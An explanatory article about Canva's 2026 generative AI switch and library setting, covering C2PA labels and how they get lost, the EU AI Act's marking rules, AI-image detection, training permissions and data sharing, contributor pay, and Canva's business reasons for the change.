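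People can lose the label by accident in ordinary office work. Brandwatch, which sells software for managing social media posts, warns customers that its built-in image editor doesn't preserve C2PA metadata. Adobe's *C2PA metadata* warns that extracting an image from a PDF may also lose the record. If a Canva user downloads a design as a PDF and sends it to a colleague, who extracts a picture for a website, the picture could lose its label without either of them noticing.

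Watermarks can make up for some of these losses. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, and it can survive screenshots, cropping and compression, according to Adobe Research. Canva's account of its labels mentions only metadata, so it is unknown whether its generated pictures also contain a watermark of this kind.

### Three designs

Suppose the choir's poster from earlier exists in three versions, and someone downloads each one and inspects the file.

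For the first version, the user kept the switch off throughout, uploaded a rehearsal photo, cut out the singer and typed the text. Under Canva's rule, Canva should add no AI metadata to the file, but the photo may already have contained some. The Pixel 10 writes "Edited using Generative AI" into pictures edited with its AI tools, and Adobe's programs write similar records. Canva doesn't explain whether such metadata survives when a user adds the photo to a design and downloads it. The poster could therefore carry an AI label from the phone, or the photo's label could be lost.

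The user of the second version also kept the switch off but added a picture of a candlelit church from the content library, which happens to be AI-generated. The poster's metadata is unknown. Canva's rule depends on which features someone has used, and adding a library picture doesn't use a generative one. On a literal reading, the poster therefore gets no label, although half of it may be synthetic. Canva could also carry over the library picture's label, if it has one. C2PA allows this, since a manifest can list the ingredients of a composite picture. Without a label, people couldn't tell from the metadata that the church is AI-generated.

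In the third version, the user generated the church with Magic Media in October and turned the switch off in November. Canva names Magic Media as a tool that adds the label, so the design should have had one from October. Nothing in the descriptions of the switch suggests that turning it off removes labels, and removing this one would be odd because the church is still in the poster. Deleting the church before downloading may or may not remove the label. The label should go too if Canva attaches it to the picture, but if Canva attaches it to the whole design, the poster might keep an AI label with no AI-generated picture left in it. Rebuilding the poster in a new design, without copying anything generated, is safer.

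Canva has asked users to disclose AI content themselves, whatever the metadata contains. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*, Canva asks anyone who publishes work they made with its generative tools, including on social media, to indicate this clearly. The request would apply to the third poster even if a screenshot had removed its label.

### Labels on real photographs

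Canva has good reason to worry about wrong labels. In 2024 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, was putting the words "Made with AI" on real photos that people had merely retouched in programs such as Photoshop. Photographers complained, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as Lawler reports in *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. The new label no longer implies that AI made the whole picture, but it is vaguer, since it can appear both on a generated picture of a singer and on a real photo of one with a microphone cable removed.

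Meta was still using the "AI info" label in 2026, according to OpenArt, a company that sells AI image tools. According to its guide, Meta adds the label whenever it finds C2PA metadata from major AI tools, even if the user hasn't declared any AI use. Users can also declare AI use when they upload. OpenArt is describing another company's system, so its account is weaker evidence than a statement from Meta would be.

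Some artists have had work labelled as AI when they believed it contained none. Creative Bloq quotes an Instagram user who opened a simple drawing in Photoshop to write "no AI" across it. Instagram then labelled the drawing as AI. The user could turn the label off, but worried that followers might believe the label.

The New York Times faced the same difficulty as a publisher that doesn't want AI labels on its photos. In November 2026, Meaghan Looram, its director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of the photo department's deputies, emailed the paper's freelance photographers, telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. A Times spokesperson confirmed this to The Verge and PetaPixel, which both reported it on 24 November, according to Brinsa's *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (2026). The instruction applies for now to version 28.0.0 and all later updates.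 The email warned that the program's AI features work "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can produce metadata that identifies photos as AI-generated, as quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026).

The Verge's report didn't identify the features, and Adobe hadn't answered its questions by then, according to anoni.net's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). The Remove tool is one plausible candidate. It sounds like ordinary retouching, but the new version also detects and removes an object's shadow and reflection.

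Adobe's rule for labels is close to Canva's. Adobe attaches C2PA metadata when someone uses a qualifying generative tool, but not for what it calls traditional AI-powered features, and users can't turn this labelling off. Photoshop has an optional setting called Content Credentials, but that controls a separate record of the editing history. In Lightroom, another Adobe photo editor, a user found an AI label on photos edited with Generative Remove even though Content Credentials was off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was intended and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs.

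Going back to Photoshop 2026 satisfies the Times, but that version's generative tools may also add labels. Adobe introduced the automatic metadata across its programs during August 2026, according to its *Generative AI content transparency*, before Photoshop 2027 came out.

A photographer using Photoshop has to know which tools are generative. Canva's switch hides most of them, so a user is less likely to pick one by accident. But avoiding an AI label wouldn't be enough for the Times, which said in 2025 that it doesn't "retouch or digitally manipulate" photos and makes only minimal adjustments to colour. A news photo of the choir with the singer moved by Magic Grab would break that rule, even though Canva would add no AI metadata.

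### What European law requires

Adobe says it applies the labels automatically because of new laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the EU law requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the images, audio, video and text those systems produce as artificially generated or manipulated, in a machine-readable form.

The article exempts providers from marking output to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the material the user put in, or its meaning. Canva's test is whether a feature creates entirely new content or significantly changes a design. The two are so similar that the company may have written its test with the law in mind, though it doesn't say so.

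Background Remover looks like standard editing, but Magic Expand would qualify less easily because it generates so much of the picture. Whether Magic Grab qualifies is arguable. If what fills the space behind a moved object changes the photo's meaning, Canva would have to argue that moving objects is standard editing. The words "to the extent" allow a tool to be exempt for some edits and not others, but Canva exempts Magic Grab as a whole.

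Under the AI Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market by that date until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output. Most of Canva's tools were launched before August 2026, so their deadline depends on the final form of that extension.

Canva, as the provider, has the duty to write these machine-readable marks. Canto's *EU AI Act*, written for customers of its image storage service, explains that a separate duty to add a visible label falls on whoever uses the AI to make the content. For pictures, that duty covers only deepfakes, which are realistic images that could pass for a record of real people, places or events, and people acting privately are exempt. A cartoon singer on a poster wouldn't need a visible label under this rule, but a designer who generated a realistic photo of a real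 church, filled with an audience that was never there, might well have to add one.

Since September 2025, mainland China has required service providers to put a label in the metadata of all generated or synthetic content, and it forbids anyone from maliciously removing the label. Taking a screenshot to get rid of the label could therefore be illegal there.

### What to promise a client or a competition

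A designer should ask what the client means by "no AI" before promising it. Many clients probably want to avoid generated pictures and text, and the switch helps with that. If the rule forbids any use of AI, Background Remover breaks it. Canva's *AI Product Terms* (2024) listed Background Remover and Magic Grab among its "AI Products". A competition judge who found that list would be unlikely to accept that a cut-out involved no AI.

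If the switch was off throughout, a designer can honestly say they didn't use the generative tools it hides. To say the design contains no AI-generated material, they also have to know where every part came from. That means using their own photos or library elements whose origin they have checked, keeping other companies' generators out of the design, and getting the same assurance from everyone who edited it. They should also avoid moving or deleting objects with Magic Grab. A precise statement is safer than a broad one. A designer could say, "I used my own photo and wrote the text myself. I removed the background with an AI tool."

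A website might still label the design as AI. Canva is looking into complaints that sites flagged cut-outs as AI. If a competition will display entries on Instagram, the designer could first post the file there privately to see whether a label appears.

A file without AI metadata isn't proof either, since a screenshot can remove the label from any generated picture. Adobe's drawing app Fresco can attach the label "Created without generative AI" to an illustration, according to Adobe's *Content Credentials in Fresco*. No comparable label appears in the descriptions of Canva's switch, so a Canva user who expects questions should keep the original photos and some dated drafts.

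## How does Canva show less AI-generated content, and why does some still appear?

Canva's library setting makes AI-generated templates and elements less likely to appear when a user searches or browses, but it doesn't remove them all. Canva hasn't claimed that it does, as the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24 (2026) pointed out.

A user opens the profile menu, chooses "Your account" and, in the AI personalization section, selects the option to show less AI-generated content. Punto Informatico found the setting in the same place in the Italian version, under "Personalizzazione dell'AI". The setting is easy to miss because the switch for the generative tools is elsewhere, under Permissions, and users may not expect "personalization" to include a control over search results.

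When the setting is on, Canva shows work by human designers and illustrators more prominently in search results and recommendations, according to לנגרמן. Existing designs don't change.

### Where the AI-generated content comes from

Canva says a small part of its library is AI content it made itself, such as abstract backgrounds and illustrations. Canva knows which items these are, so it should be able to apply the setting to them reliably. It hasn't said how small the share is, and the share probably varies a lot between searches. A search for a purple gradient is likely to return more of this material than a search for a photo of a particular town hall.

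Canva's *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* (2026) states that outside contributors may not submit AI-generated content and that Canva may use automated tools to review their submissions. Canva described this as a clarification of existing rules, so the ban is older than the library setting.

The ban's boundary is unclear. Canva encourages contributors to use AI for ideas and to work more efficiently, but refuses anything generated "to the degree where you could not consider the final content wholly yours". An illustrator can therefore ask a chatbot for ten ideas for a concert poster and draw one of them. It is less clear whether the illustrator can draw the singer and have a generator paint the audience. Honest contributors could disagree about that, so some partly generated pictures could end up in the library.

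The update mentions no way to declare a picture as AI-made, which makes sense under a ban, since a contributor who breaks the rule has little reason to admit it. Other marketplaces allow AI-generated work and ask for disclosure. Adobe Stock, which offers pictures and video, accepts generated images under labelling rules. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require contributors to have the necessary rights and to keep the names of artists and real people out of their prompts, titles and keywords. MotionElements, another stock marketplace, makes contributors keep AI-generated and other work in separate accounts. Its *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* says the company may remove misrepresented content and suspend or close the account.

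A marketplace that bans AI-generated work probably ends up with less of it than one that accepts it with a label. But work that gets past a ban has no label, so it is the hardest for a setting like Canva's to catch. A marketplace that requires labels can therefore hide a larger share of its AI-generated work.

Templates are harder to classify because they combine many elements. Suppose a contributor designs a template by hand but uses one of Canva's AI-generated backgrounds. If Canva counts the template as AI-generated, the setting makes a human designer's work harder to find. If it doesn't, the user still sees an AI-generated background. Canva hasn't explained how it treats these templates.

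### Ranking lower and filtering out

A service can reduce AI-generated content in search results by filtering it out or by ranking it lower, which still leaves it in the results.

Search systems usually score each item on how well it matches the request, then sort by score. A service can rank AI-generated items lower by subtracting a penalty from their scores. If an AI-generated picture of a candlelit church scores 90 and the penalty is 20, it drops to 70, behind a real photo that scores 75 but ahead of one that scores 60. An AI-generated picture that fits the request very well can therefore stay near the top if the penalty is mild.

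Canva's promise of "less" AI-generated content could mean that it filters out some of that content, ranks it lower, or does both. לנגרמן says human work becomes more prominent, which sounds like ranking, but filtering would have a similar effect because removing some items moves the others up.

This invented example shows how much depends on the method and on what Canva can recognise. A search for "church" returns 1,000 items, 50 of them AI-generated. Canva made 30 of those and labelled them all. Contributors submitted the other 20 against the rules, and 8 of these have a label, perhaps because the program that made them wrote one into the file.

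| What the service does | Items left | AI-generated items left | Share that is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Removes every labelled item | 962 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Removes only Canva's own AI content | 970 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Ranks AI-generated items lower | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Few people scroll through all 1,000 results, so ranking can help more than the last row suggests. If Canva moved all 38 labelled items to the end, the first 962 results would be the same as with the filter. A user who looked at the first 100 would see about one AI-generated item on average, instead of five.

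Ranking is much less effective for unusual searches. If a search for a rare musical instrument returns only twelve pictures and five are AI-generated, the user will probably look at all twelve, whatever their order. A filter would leave seven, but for some searches it would leave nothing, which may be a reason for a company to prefer ranking.

Neither method affects the 12 unlabelled items. *The choice should always be yours* (Collins, 2026) warned that the setting "isn't 100% accurate" and that some AI content might still appear. Unlabelled work is one likely reason. To find it, Canva would need software that analyses the picture itself.

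### How reliable is detection software?

An AI-image detector is a model trained on many real and generated pictures. It gives each new picture a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a picture counts as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more generated pictures but also flags more human work by mistake.

Detectors can do well in controlled tests. Roca and colleagues at Microsoft published *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* in 2025, using about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who played an online quiz. The players were right 62 percent of the time and did especially badly with natural and urban landscapes. Microsoft reported that its own detector was right more than 95 percent of the time on both real and generated pictures.

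Detectors can do far worse on pictures from the open internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. It measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real picture. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. For images, the detectors' AUC was 45 percent lower than on older test sets. The fakes were deceptive pictures, not stock illustrations, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to Canva's library. But it suggests that a detector can lose much of its accuracy on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and image generators have changed a great deal since 2024.

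In a library where most work is human, a detector with a 5 percent error rate can flag more human work than AI-generated work. In the invented search, removing the labelled items left 962, of which 12 were AI-generated and 950 were made by people. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch about 11 of the 12 but also flag about 48 of the 950, so roughly four out of five flagged pictures would be human work. If it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human work, it would still hide nine or ten human pictures along with the 11 generated ones.

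If a detector wrongly flags a human-made picture, ranking does less harm than filtering because the picture moves down the results but users can still find it. Canva therefore has a good reason to rank rather than filter if it uses a detector here, though it hasn't disclosed whether it does. The automated tools mentioned in its contributor rules may include a detector, but those tools review submissions, and the library setting doesn't necessarily depend on them.

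In *False AI rejections for Canva designs*, a September 2025 post on Adobe's forum, a designer complained that Adobe Stock had rejected two seamless patterns as AI-generated and had 48 more designs awaiting review. The designer said they had made the patterns in Canva from ordinary shapes, icons and text, and that a detector called Isgen had rated sample files as entirely human-made. The post can't establish who was right, since a detector can also miss AI-generated work. But a designer disputing a rejection has little evidence to offer except screenshots of the work in progress and the result from another fallible detector.

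### What the setting could mean for contributors' pay

Canva pays contributors from a royalty pool, which it calculates each month. The pool grows with Canva's subscription revenue, but its size is confidential. Template designers earn a share based on how often people on free and paid plans download, print or present designs made from their templates. For elements such as photos and illustrations, only "Pro element usages" count. This description dates from when Canva had 85 million users, less than a third of the latest count, so details may have changed.

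Contributors should benefit when their work is easier to find. Canva advises template designers to promote their work, saying that more exports bring more earnings. If the library setting replaces an AI-generated illustration with one by a person, that person may gain an export.

Contributors as a group may gain nothing, however, because the pool depends on subscriptions and not on how often people use contributors' work. In an invented month, for example, the pool is $1,000 and contributors' work is used 10,000 times. If each use counts equally, it is worth 10 cents, and an illustrator whose work is used 100 times earns $10. Now some users turn on the library setting and choose contributors' pictures 100 more times, in place of Canva's own AI-generated ones. The pool is still $1,000, so each use is now worth 9.9 cents. If the illustrator gets ten of the extra uses, they earn $10.89. A contributor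 who stays at 100 uses earns $9.90.

This assumes that Canva's own AI content takes nothing from the pool. If it does take a share, or if the setting also demotes AI-generated work that contributors submitted against the rules, contributors who follow the rules would get some of the money that now goes to that content. Contributors as a group could also earn more if enough users kept paying for Canva because of the setting, since that would enlarge the pool.

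Most Canva users are on the Free plan, and creators are less certain to gain when these users turn the setting on. A template designer can earn a royalty from a Free user, but an illustrator probably gets nothing when that user chooses one of their free drawings.

Visibility also matters to contributors because it counts in Canva's reviews of them, which have taken place about every three months since January 2026. The reviews measure how often users see a contributor's work, add it to a design and publish the result, according to Canva's *Contributor Quality and Participation Standards*. Canva notifies contributors who score low compared with others in similar categories. After a second low review, it may limit their submissions, pause their accounts or remove them from the program. A person confirms each of these decisions.

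Because the reviews compare contributors with one another, a setting that gives every human contributor a few more views shouldn't change who falls to the bottom. But if the setting wrongly treats one illustrator's work as AI-generated, their views would fall while their competitors' rose, and after about six months they could lose their place. The person who confirms the decision would need to know that a wrong flag had caused the drop. No such case has been reported so far, and the risk would be small as long as few people use the setting.

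The same reviews also count how many new pieces each contributor gets approved, and contributors who publish far fewer than most of their peers receive a warning. Generating pictures is the quickest way to publish more, so this rule gives those who are falling behind a reason to break the ban on AI-generated work. Canva says it counts only approved content so as to favour quality over volume, but that works only if its reviewers can recognise generated pictures.

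Canva has also paid some contributors for letting it train AI on their work. In 2023 it promised them $200 million over three years, as *Canva magic studio ai design new tools* (2023) reported. Those payments are separate from royalties, and the library setting doesn't affect them.

### Pinterest, TikTok and DuckDuckGo

Other services introduced similar controls in 2025, and they ran into the same problem of recognising what is AI-generated.

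Pinterest, where people collect pictures for ideas, added its control in October 2025. Users can ask to see fewer AI-generated pictures in categories such as beauty, art, fashion and home decor through their recommendation settings. This is more precise than Canva's single setting, because someone planning a kitchen can see fewer AI-generated rooms without also reducing AI-generated art. Pinterest identifies AI content from metadata and its own detectors, and people can appeal if it labels their picture wrongly. Canva described no such appeal for contributors in its announcement, though they would find one useful if the library setting relied on detection.

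In November 2025, TikTok announced a slider for AI-generated video in its "For You" feed of recommended videos. It sits among the topic controls, where users can already ask for more or less of subjects such as dance or sport. Unlike Canva's setting, it also lets people ask for more AI content. To identify AI-generated videos, TikTok relies on labels from the people who post, on metadata and on its own detection. At the same time, it announced a test of invisible watermarks that only TikTok could read. It had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos by then, but nobody can work out what share the slider misses without knowing how many AI-generated videos had no label.

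The search engine DuckDuckGo took a different approach in July 2025. Its image search has a menu for hiding AI-generated pictures, which relies on volunteer-maintained lists of websites known for publishing them. The filter checks where a picture comes from, not the picture itself. This takes little computing power and is predictable, and illustrators with their own websites are unlikely to disappear from the results because a detector mistook their style for AI. But an AI-generated picture of a church on a newspaper's or travel agent's site will get through, and a real photo on a listed site will be hidden. DuckDuckGo said that the filter wouldn't catch everything but would greatly reduce the number of AI-generated images.

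Neither Canva nor the other three companies gave a measured reduction in AI-generated content when they launched their controls. A user can roughly check Canva's reduction by running the same search with the setting off and then on, and counting the AI-generated items among the first 100 results each time. The count will be least reliable for realistic landscapes, which players in Microsoft's quiz found hard to judge. It is easier to compare the two lists and see which items have moved or disappeared, since that shows what Canva itself treats as AI-generated.

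## Does the switch stop Canva from training AI on your designs?

The switch does not appear to stop Canva from training AI on a user's designs. It controls whether the user sees Canva's generative tools, while separate privacy controls determine whether Canva may use their work to improve its AI. Someone who hides every generative tool can therefore still be letting Canva train on their designs, and refusing training does not remove tools such as Magic Media.

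TecStudio and לנגרמן both describe the November settings in terms of what users see, and neither mentions training. Canva's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 15 April, directs people who want to manage training to the company's privacy controls. That update came seven months before the switch appeared, so the policy doesn't rule out a link between the switch and training. But if the switch also stopped training, Canva would have had good reason to advertise that.

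Users can easily miss the training permissions because they are on a separate page from the new AI settings. The new settings are under Permissions and in the AI personalization section of "Your account", where users can also manage Memories, the information Canva saves about them to tailor the service. The training permissions are also under "Your account", but on the "Privacy controls" page, according to Canva.

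### What Canva can learn from a design

Canva's policy allows it to analyse people's activity, designs and uploads to train its models, if their privacy settings allow it. Canva gives the example of labelling the parts of a picture, such as the background or the eyes, to improve photo editing tools.

Suppose Canva trains a background remover on a photo of a choir singer. Software compares the model's outline of the singer with a correct one, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its next outline will be closer. After many photos, the model can cut out singers who weren't in those photos.

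Training therefore matters even to people who never generate anything. Phillip Ward, who leads privacy engineering at Canva, explained at a conference in June 2025 that "even the humble background remover" and the template search need data that represents Canva's users (Ward, 2025, *Enterprise-Scale Privacy for AI*). He also described a system for applying users' choices about their data to more than 100 models. Many of the tools that could benefit from a user's photos stay on when generative AI is switched off.

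Canva can also learn from how people use it, without looking at the content of their designs. If a user searches for "choir poster", ignores eight templates and picks the ninth, that choice is evidence that the ninth suits the search.

### The two permissions and their defaults

Canva's privacy controls have separate permissions for general usage and activity and for the content of a user's designs. The Phoblographer, a photography site, says general usage includes popular colour and font combinations and the buttons people use. It quotes Canva's assurance that this "does not include your private design content".

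General usage is on by default for individual users. The Phoblographer's writer found it already on after opening a new account and had to turn it off by hand. According to Canva's label for the setting, as quoted by the University of Edinburgh, general usage helps Canva build AI features "unless you turn this off".

Sources disagree about whether the content permission is on by default. BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?*, which the site last checked on 1 June 2026, lists both permissions as on by default for Free and Pro users. Terms.Law's *What Canva AI's Terms Actually Say* also describes AI training as on by default for them. If these two sources are right, Canva may be training on the designs of users who have never seen the setting.

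BAA Atlas and Terms.Law are probably wrong about the default for content. Canva's Terms of Use, as The Phoblographer quotes them, allow the company to use people's content for AI "if you opt-in to do so via the privacy settings". Canva's subsidiary Affinity told customers in its 2024 *privacy policy update* that Canva didn't train on users' content without permission and that "users are opted out by default". BAA Atlas contradicts its own verdict by summarising Canva's AI Product Terms, updated in November 2025, as requiring customers to opt in. A staff guide from the company Partners Dogs, based on Canva's AI safety page, also describes training on content as off unless someone turns it on. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that BAA Atlas and Terms.Law applied the default for general usage to both permissions.

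Canva's April 2026 policy doesn't settle the question, because it tells users that they can "manage" training without giving the default. Canva's help page explains how to reach the permissions but doesn't list their defaults either. These are therefore the most likely defaults:

| Permission | What it covers | Free and Pro | Teams, Business and Enterprise | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General usage | How people use Canva | On | Unclear | Unclear |
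| Content | Designs and uploads | Probably off | Off and locked, according to BAA Atlas | Off and locked |

Checking both takes a minute and is worthwhile, because an account that is several years old may have settings its owner has forgotten.

Even with both turned off, Canva may still use your designs to develop models that detect breaches of its rules, such as pornographic or copyright-protected material. It separately reserves the right to use account content this way, and its policy mentions the privacy controls only in connection with training that improves the service.

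Refusing also doesn't undo earlier training. Each picture used has already changed the model's parameters slightly, and Canva can't simply subtract that change afterwards. Under Canva's policy, processing done before someone withdraws consent remains lawful. Anyone unsure about allowing training therefore loses less by refusing now and agreeing later than by doing the reverse.

### Company and school accounts

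For schools, Canva makes the promise directly. Its privacy policy states that it won't use the content of Canva Education users for AI training.

The evidence for Teams, Business and Enterprise is less direct. BAA Atlas, citing Canva's Trust Center, reports that Canva doesn't use content from these plans to improve its AI features and that members can't turn the permission on. Terms.Law reports the same. This fits Canva's help page, which explains that a lock icon marks preferences people can't turn on because of their account type or membership in a managed team. But Canva's privacy policy rules out training only for Education, so a company with confidential designs should get a contract that rules it out too.

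The promise is about content, and it is unclear whether Canva also excludes business users' activity data from AI training. Canva collects activity data for analytics and machine learning. Neither BAA Atlas nor Terms.Law mentions the Nonprofit plan.

A poster that a freelancer makes in a client's Business team should fall under the exclusion. But if the freelancer copies it to a personal Free account and has allowed training there, Canva could presumably train on the copy. It is less clear what happens when two people with different settings edit the same design.

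People who signed up for Canva with a work email address may lose control of their choice. Canva can transfer the account to their employer, whose administrator can then change its privacy preferences. Canva promises to notify them first so they can move their designs to a personal account.

### What Canva sends to other companies

Using a generative tool can send a user's material outside Canva, whether or not anyone trains AI on it. Canva (2024) told users in its AI Product Terms that it shares their input, including any personal data in it, with the outside companies whose technology it uses, such as OpenAI in the United States. Canva's terms for an AI beta test define input as the text people type and the images and other content they upload.

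Canva relies on these suppliers because it doesn't build all its AI itself. In an interview published by OpenAI, Canva co-founder Cameron Adams said Canva combines its own research with technology from companies including OpenAI and Leonardo.Ai. Canva may rely less on outside companies now. לנגרמן's report links to news of Canva Craft, Canva's own model for making pictures and designs, and requests handled by that model might not need to go to an outside AI company.

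Suppose a choir's secretary pastes a list of singers' names and phone numbers into Magic Write and asks for a contact sheet. If an outside model writes the sheet, the model's supplier receives the list from Canva, even if it never uses the list for training.

According to Canva's policy, the privacy controls cover how Canva and its service providers may use people's data to train AI. They don't prevent this transfer, because the supplier still needs the secretary's list to answer the request.

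OpenAI's *business terms* let customers keep ownership of what they enter. But the customer here is Canva, not the secretary, and Canva may have negotiated different terms. The secretary could also own the list and still not know how long a supplier keeps a copy. The University of Edinburgh warns that data sent to the United States may have less protection, depending on where the user lives, and advises people not to enter private or sensitive information.

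The generative AI switch does help here in practice. If it hides Magic Write, the secretary can't paste the list there, so none of it reaches a supplier that way. For someone who handles other people's personal details, this may be a better reason to use the switch than disliking AI-generated pictures.

Content from a design could still reach an outside supplier after the generative tools are hidden. Canva uses outside technology for only some of its AI products, and it is unclear whether Background Remover and Magic Grab are among them. If they are, a photo could reach a supplier when someone cuts out its subject. A collaborator who still has the generative tools could also paste text from a shared design into one of them. Hiding the tools also doesn't recall anything a user has already sent.

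Apps made by other companies are a separate risk. Canva's privacy policy doesn't cover what those companies do with people's information, and Canva advises anyone who objects to sharing data with an app not to install it. If a user adds an image generator from the apps menu, turning off both training permissions doesn't restrict what its maker does with the user's data.

People can also connect an outside AI assistant to Canva so that it can find or open their designs. Canva's *Usage policy* forbids the companies behind these connections from using Canva data to train their own AI, and from collecting designs in the background unless the user has opted in. Users have to trust the companies to follow these rules and Canva to enforce them.

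### The $200 million for contributors

In 2023, Canva committed $200 million to contributors who let it train AI on their work. The money isn't for ordinary users, so a Free user who allows training on a wedding invitation has no apparent claim to it.

The money may not all be for training. In a 2024 email, Affinity described the commitment as "$200 million in AI and content royalties", which suggests that the total also includes what contributors ordinarily earn when people use their work. If most of the money was royalties that Canva would have paid anyway, contributors could receive little extra for training.

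The $200 million averages about $67 million a year over three years, or 1.7 percent of Canva's 2025 revenue of $4 billion. The three years should have ended around October 2026, shortly before the switch appeared. There seems to be no public account of how much Canva has paid, how many contributors agreed to training or what a typical contributor received. It is also unclear whether Canva will make a new commitment.

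It is also unclear whether contributors must opt in or opt out. Affinity wrote that Canva pays them "if they allow" training, which sounds like opting in. BAA Atlas reports that contributors can opt out of having their templates used, which suggests that Canva uses the templates unless contributors object.

Canva has also defended its approach to AI by pointing to its ordinary payments. In City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate*, a Canva representative stressed that the company had always shared revenue with the people who make its content. But an illustrator earns a royalty when somebody uses a particular drawing. A model trained on that drawing can help produce thousands of other pictures without anyone using the original, so contributors have reason to want a separate payment for training.

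### Which setting covers which concern

| Concern | Setting | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the generative tools | Generative AI switch, under Permissions | Background Remover, Magic Grab and probably other companies' apps |
| Seeing AI-generated content in the library | Library setting, under AI personalization | Items that Canva still shows, and existing designs |
| Training on my designs | Content permission, under Privacy controls | Earlier training and possibly safety models |
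| Data sent to AI suppliers | No dedicated setting, but the generative AI switch closes the main route | Earlier requests, other companies' apps and possibly the editing tools that stay on |

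## Why did Canva offer a way out of features it had spent years building?

Canva probably added the switch because some users had asked for one and because adding it took little work and carried little risk. The company had already built similar controls for administrators, and the AI tools stayed on unless someone turned them off. Nobody outside Canva has documented how it made the decision, so any explanation has to be inferred from the timing, the company's statements and what the switch does for its business.

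### From Magic Studio to Canva AI 2.0

Canva added generative AI in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Gordon (2026), in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*. It was wary of advertising the tools as "AI" and preferred "magic", a word that survives in names such as Magic Write. In October 2023 it launched Magic Studio, which Weatherbed (2023) described as a suite meant to let people create content whatever their design experience. Canva promoted the suite to both individuals and organisations, but the controls it launched at the same time, called Canva Shield, were mainly for organisations. Individuals had the tools without the controls for three years.

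In September 2024 Canva raised the price of its Teams plan. The Verge reported that the yearly bill for some American teams of up to five people would rise from $120 to $500, with a discount in the first year. Canva justified the increase by pointing to how much the product had grown, including its generative AI tools. It gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the increase was for AI. Teams with no interest in AI had to pay the new price too. Canva also announced no discount for individual Pro users who use the switch to hide the tools.

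Canva then put more of its own people to work on AI. It gave its staff of more than 5,000 a week to learn about the technology, and in October 2025 it released its own design model. Many image generators return a flat picture, so if the date on a poster is wrong, the user may have to generate the whole poster again. Canva's model produces designs with separate layers and objects (Mehta, 2025, *Canva launches its own design model*), so the user can just retype the date.

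The same release put generative AI in more places, so anyone who wanted to avoid it encountered it more often. Users could call on an assistant, Ask Canva, by mentioning it inside a design, and a feature called "AI Where You Work" added generative tools throughout Canva's search and design menus, according to Newsbytes.PH.

Mediaweek's *Canva's new AI suite sparks agency jitters* reported that the October release made some advertising agencies uneasy. Canva's representative replied that the tools would take over tedious work and leave the imagination to people, and said, "We don't want to interrupt flow." A designer who keeps closing an AI panel might say that the tools were already interrupting their work.

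Canva AI 2.0 followed in April 2026. Cliff Obrecht, Canva's co-founder and chief operating officer, told Gordon that the company had to rebuild its whole platform for it. In one of Gordon's examples, Canva searches the web overnight for technology news, identifies popular topics, then creates and schedules social media posts about them. Quartz (2026) reports that Perkins called the two years before the launch a "long dark tunnel" because nobody knew whether the work would succeed.

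### What Perkins promised in April

Perkins presented this launch, the biggest product change in Canva's history, as optional. After interviewing Perkins, Heath (2026) reported in *Canva won't make you use its new AI* that people who disliked AI could go on using Canva "exactly the way you always use it". Heath thought Canva was betting that a gentler approach suited its users, most of whom, such as teachers, shop owners and salespeople, have no special interest in AI.

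The promise was narrower than Heath's title may suggest. In April, Canva kept its ordinary editor, so users could ignore the AI and make a poster without typing a request. But it didn't offer to remove the AI buttons from that editor, and users couldn't hide the AI until November.

This makes the switch look less like a reversal. Canva had already accepted that some users wouldn't want the new tools, and seven months later it gave those users a more convenient way to avoid them.

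### The slowdown

Soon after the launch, more people used the new features than Canva had expected. This raised its costs, so it slowed the rollout to further users, as Weinberg and Palazzolo first reported in August 2026 in *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition*. Canva also cut its forecast for the year's revenue growth by a third, to 20 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026), which implies an earlier forecast of about 30 percent. On 2025 revenue of $4 billion, the difference is roughly $400 million.

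Canva grew more slowly because its product was too popular. Bratton reports in *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot* that Canva had expected the AI features to persuade people to subscribe. If fewer people get the features, fewer people upgrade. Dina (2026) reports in *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* that two of Canva's investors, Blackbird and Airtree, responded by lowering their valuation of the company by $7.1 billion to $34.9 billion.

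That summer, Perkins said Canva had to make each AI task cheaper before it could offer the features more widely. In September, co-founder Cameron Adams discussed the slowdown in John (2026), *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout*. He advised other companies to look beyond the biggest AI models, but didn't suggest that they buy less AI.

Canva was also talking more about human work by then. That September, it promoted an update of more than 100 features as a way to "automate the tedious, keep the craft", a phrase Coggan (2026) put in a headline. Adams told Gordon the same month that the aim was to bring in a "human element" and get "beyond AI slop", a common insult for careless generated material. Adams argued that people shouldn't send out whatever the AI produces and need Canva to rework it first. That argument helps Canva whether or not a user likes AI, because people who start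 from a generated draft and people who start from an empty page both need editing software.

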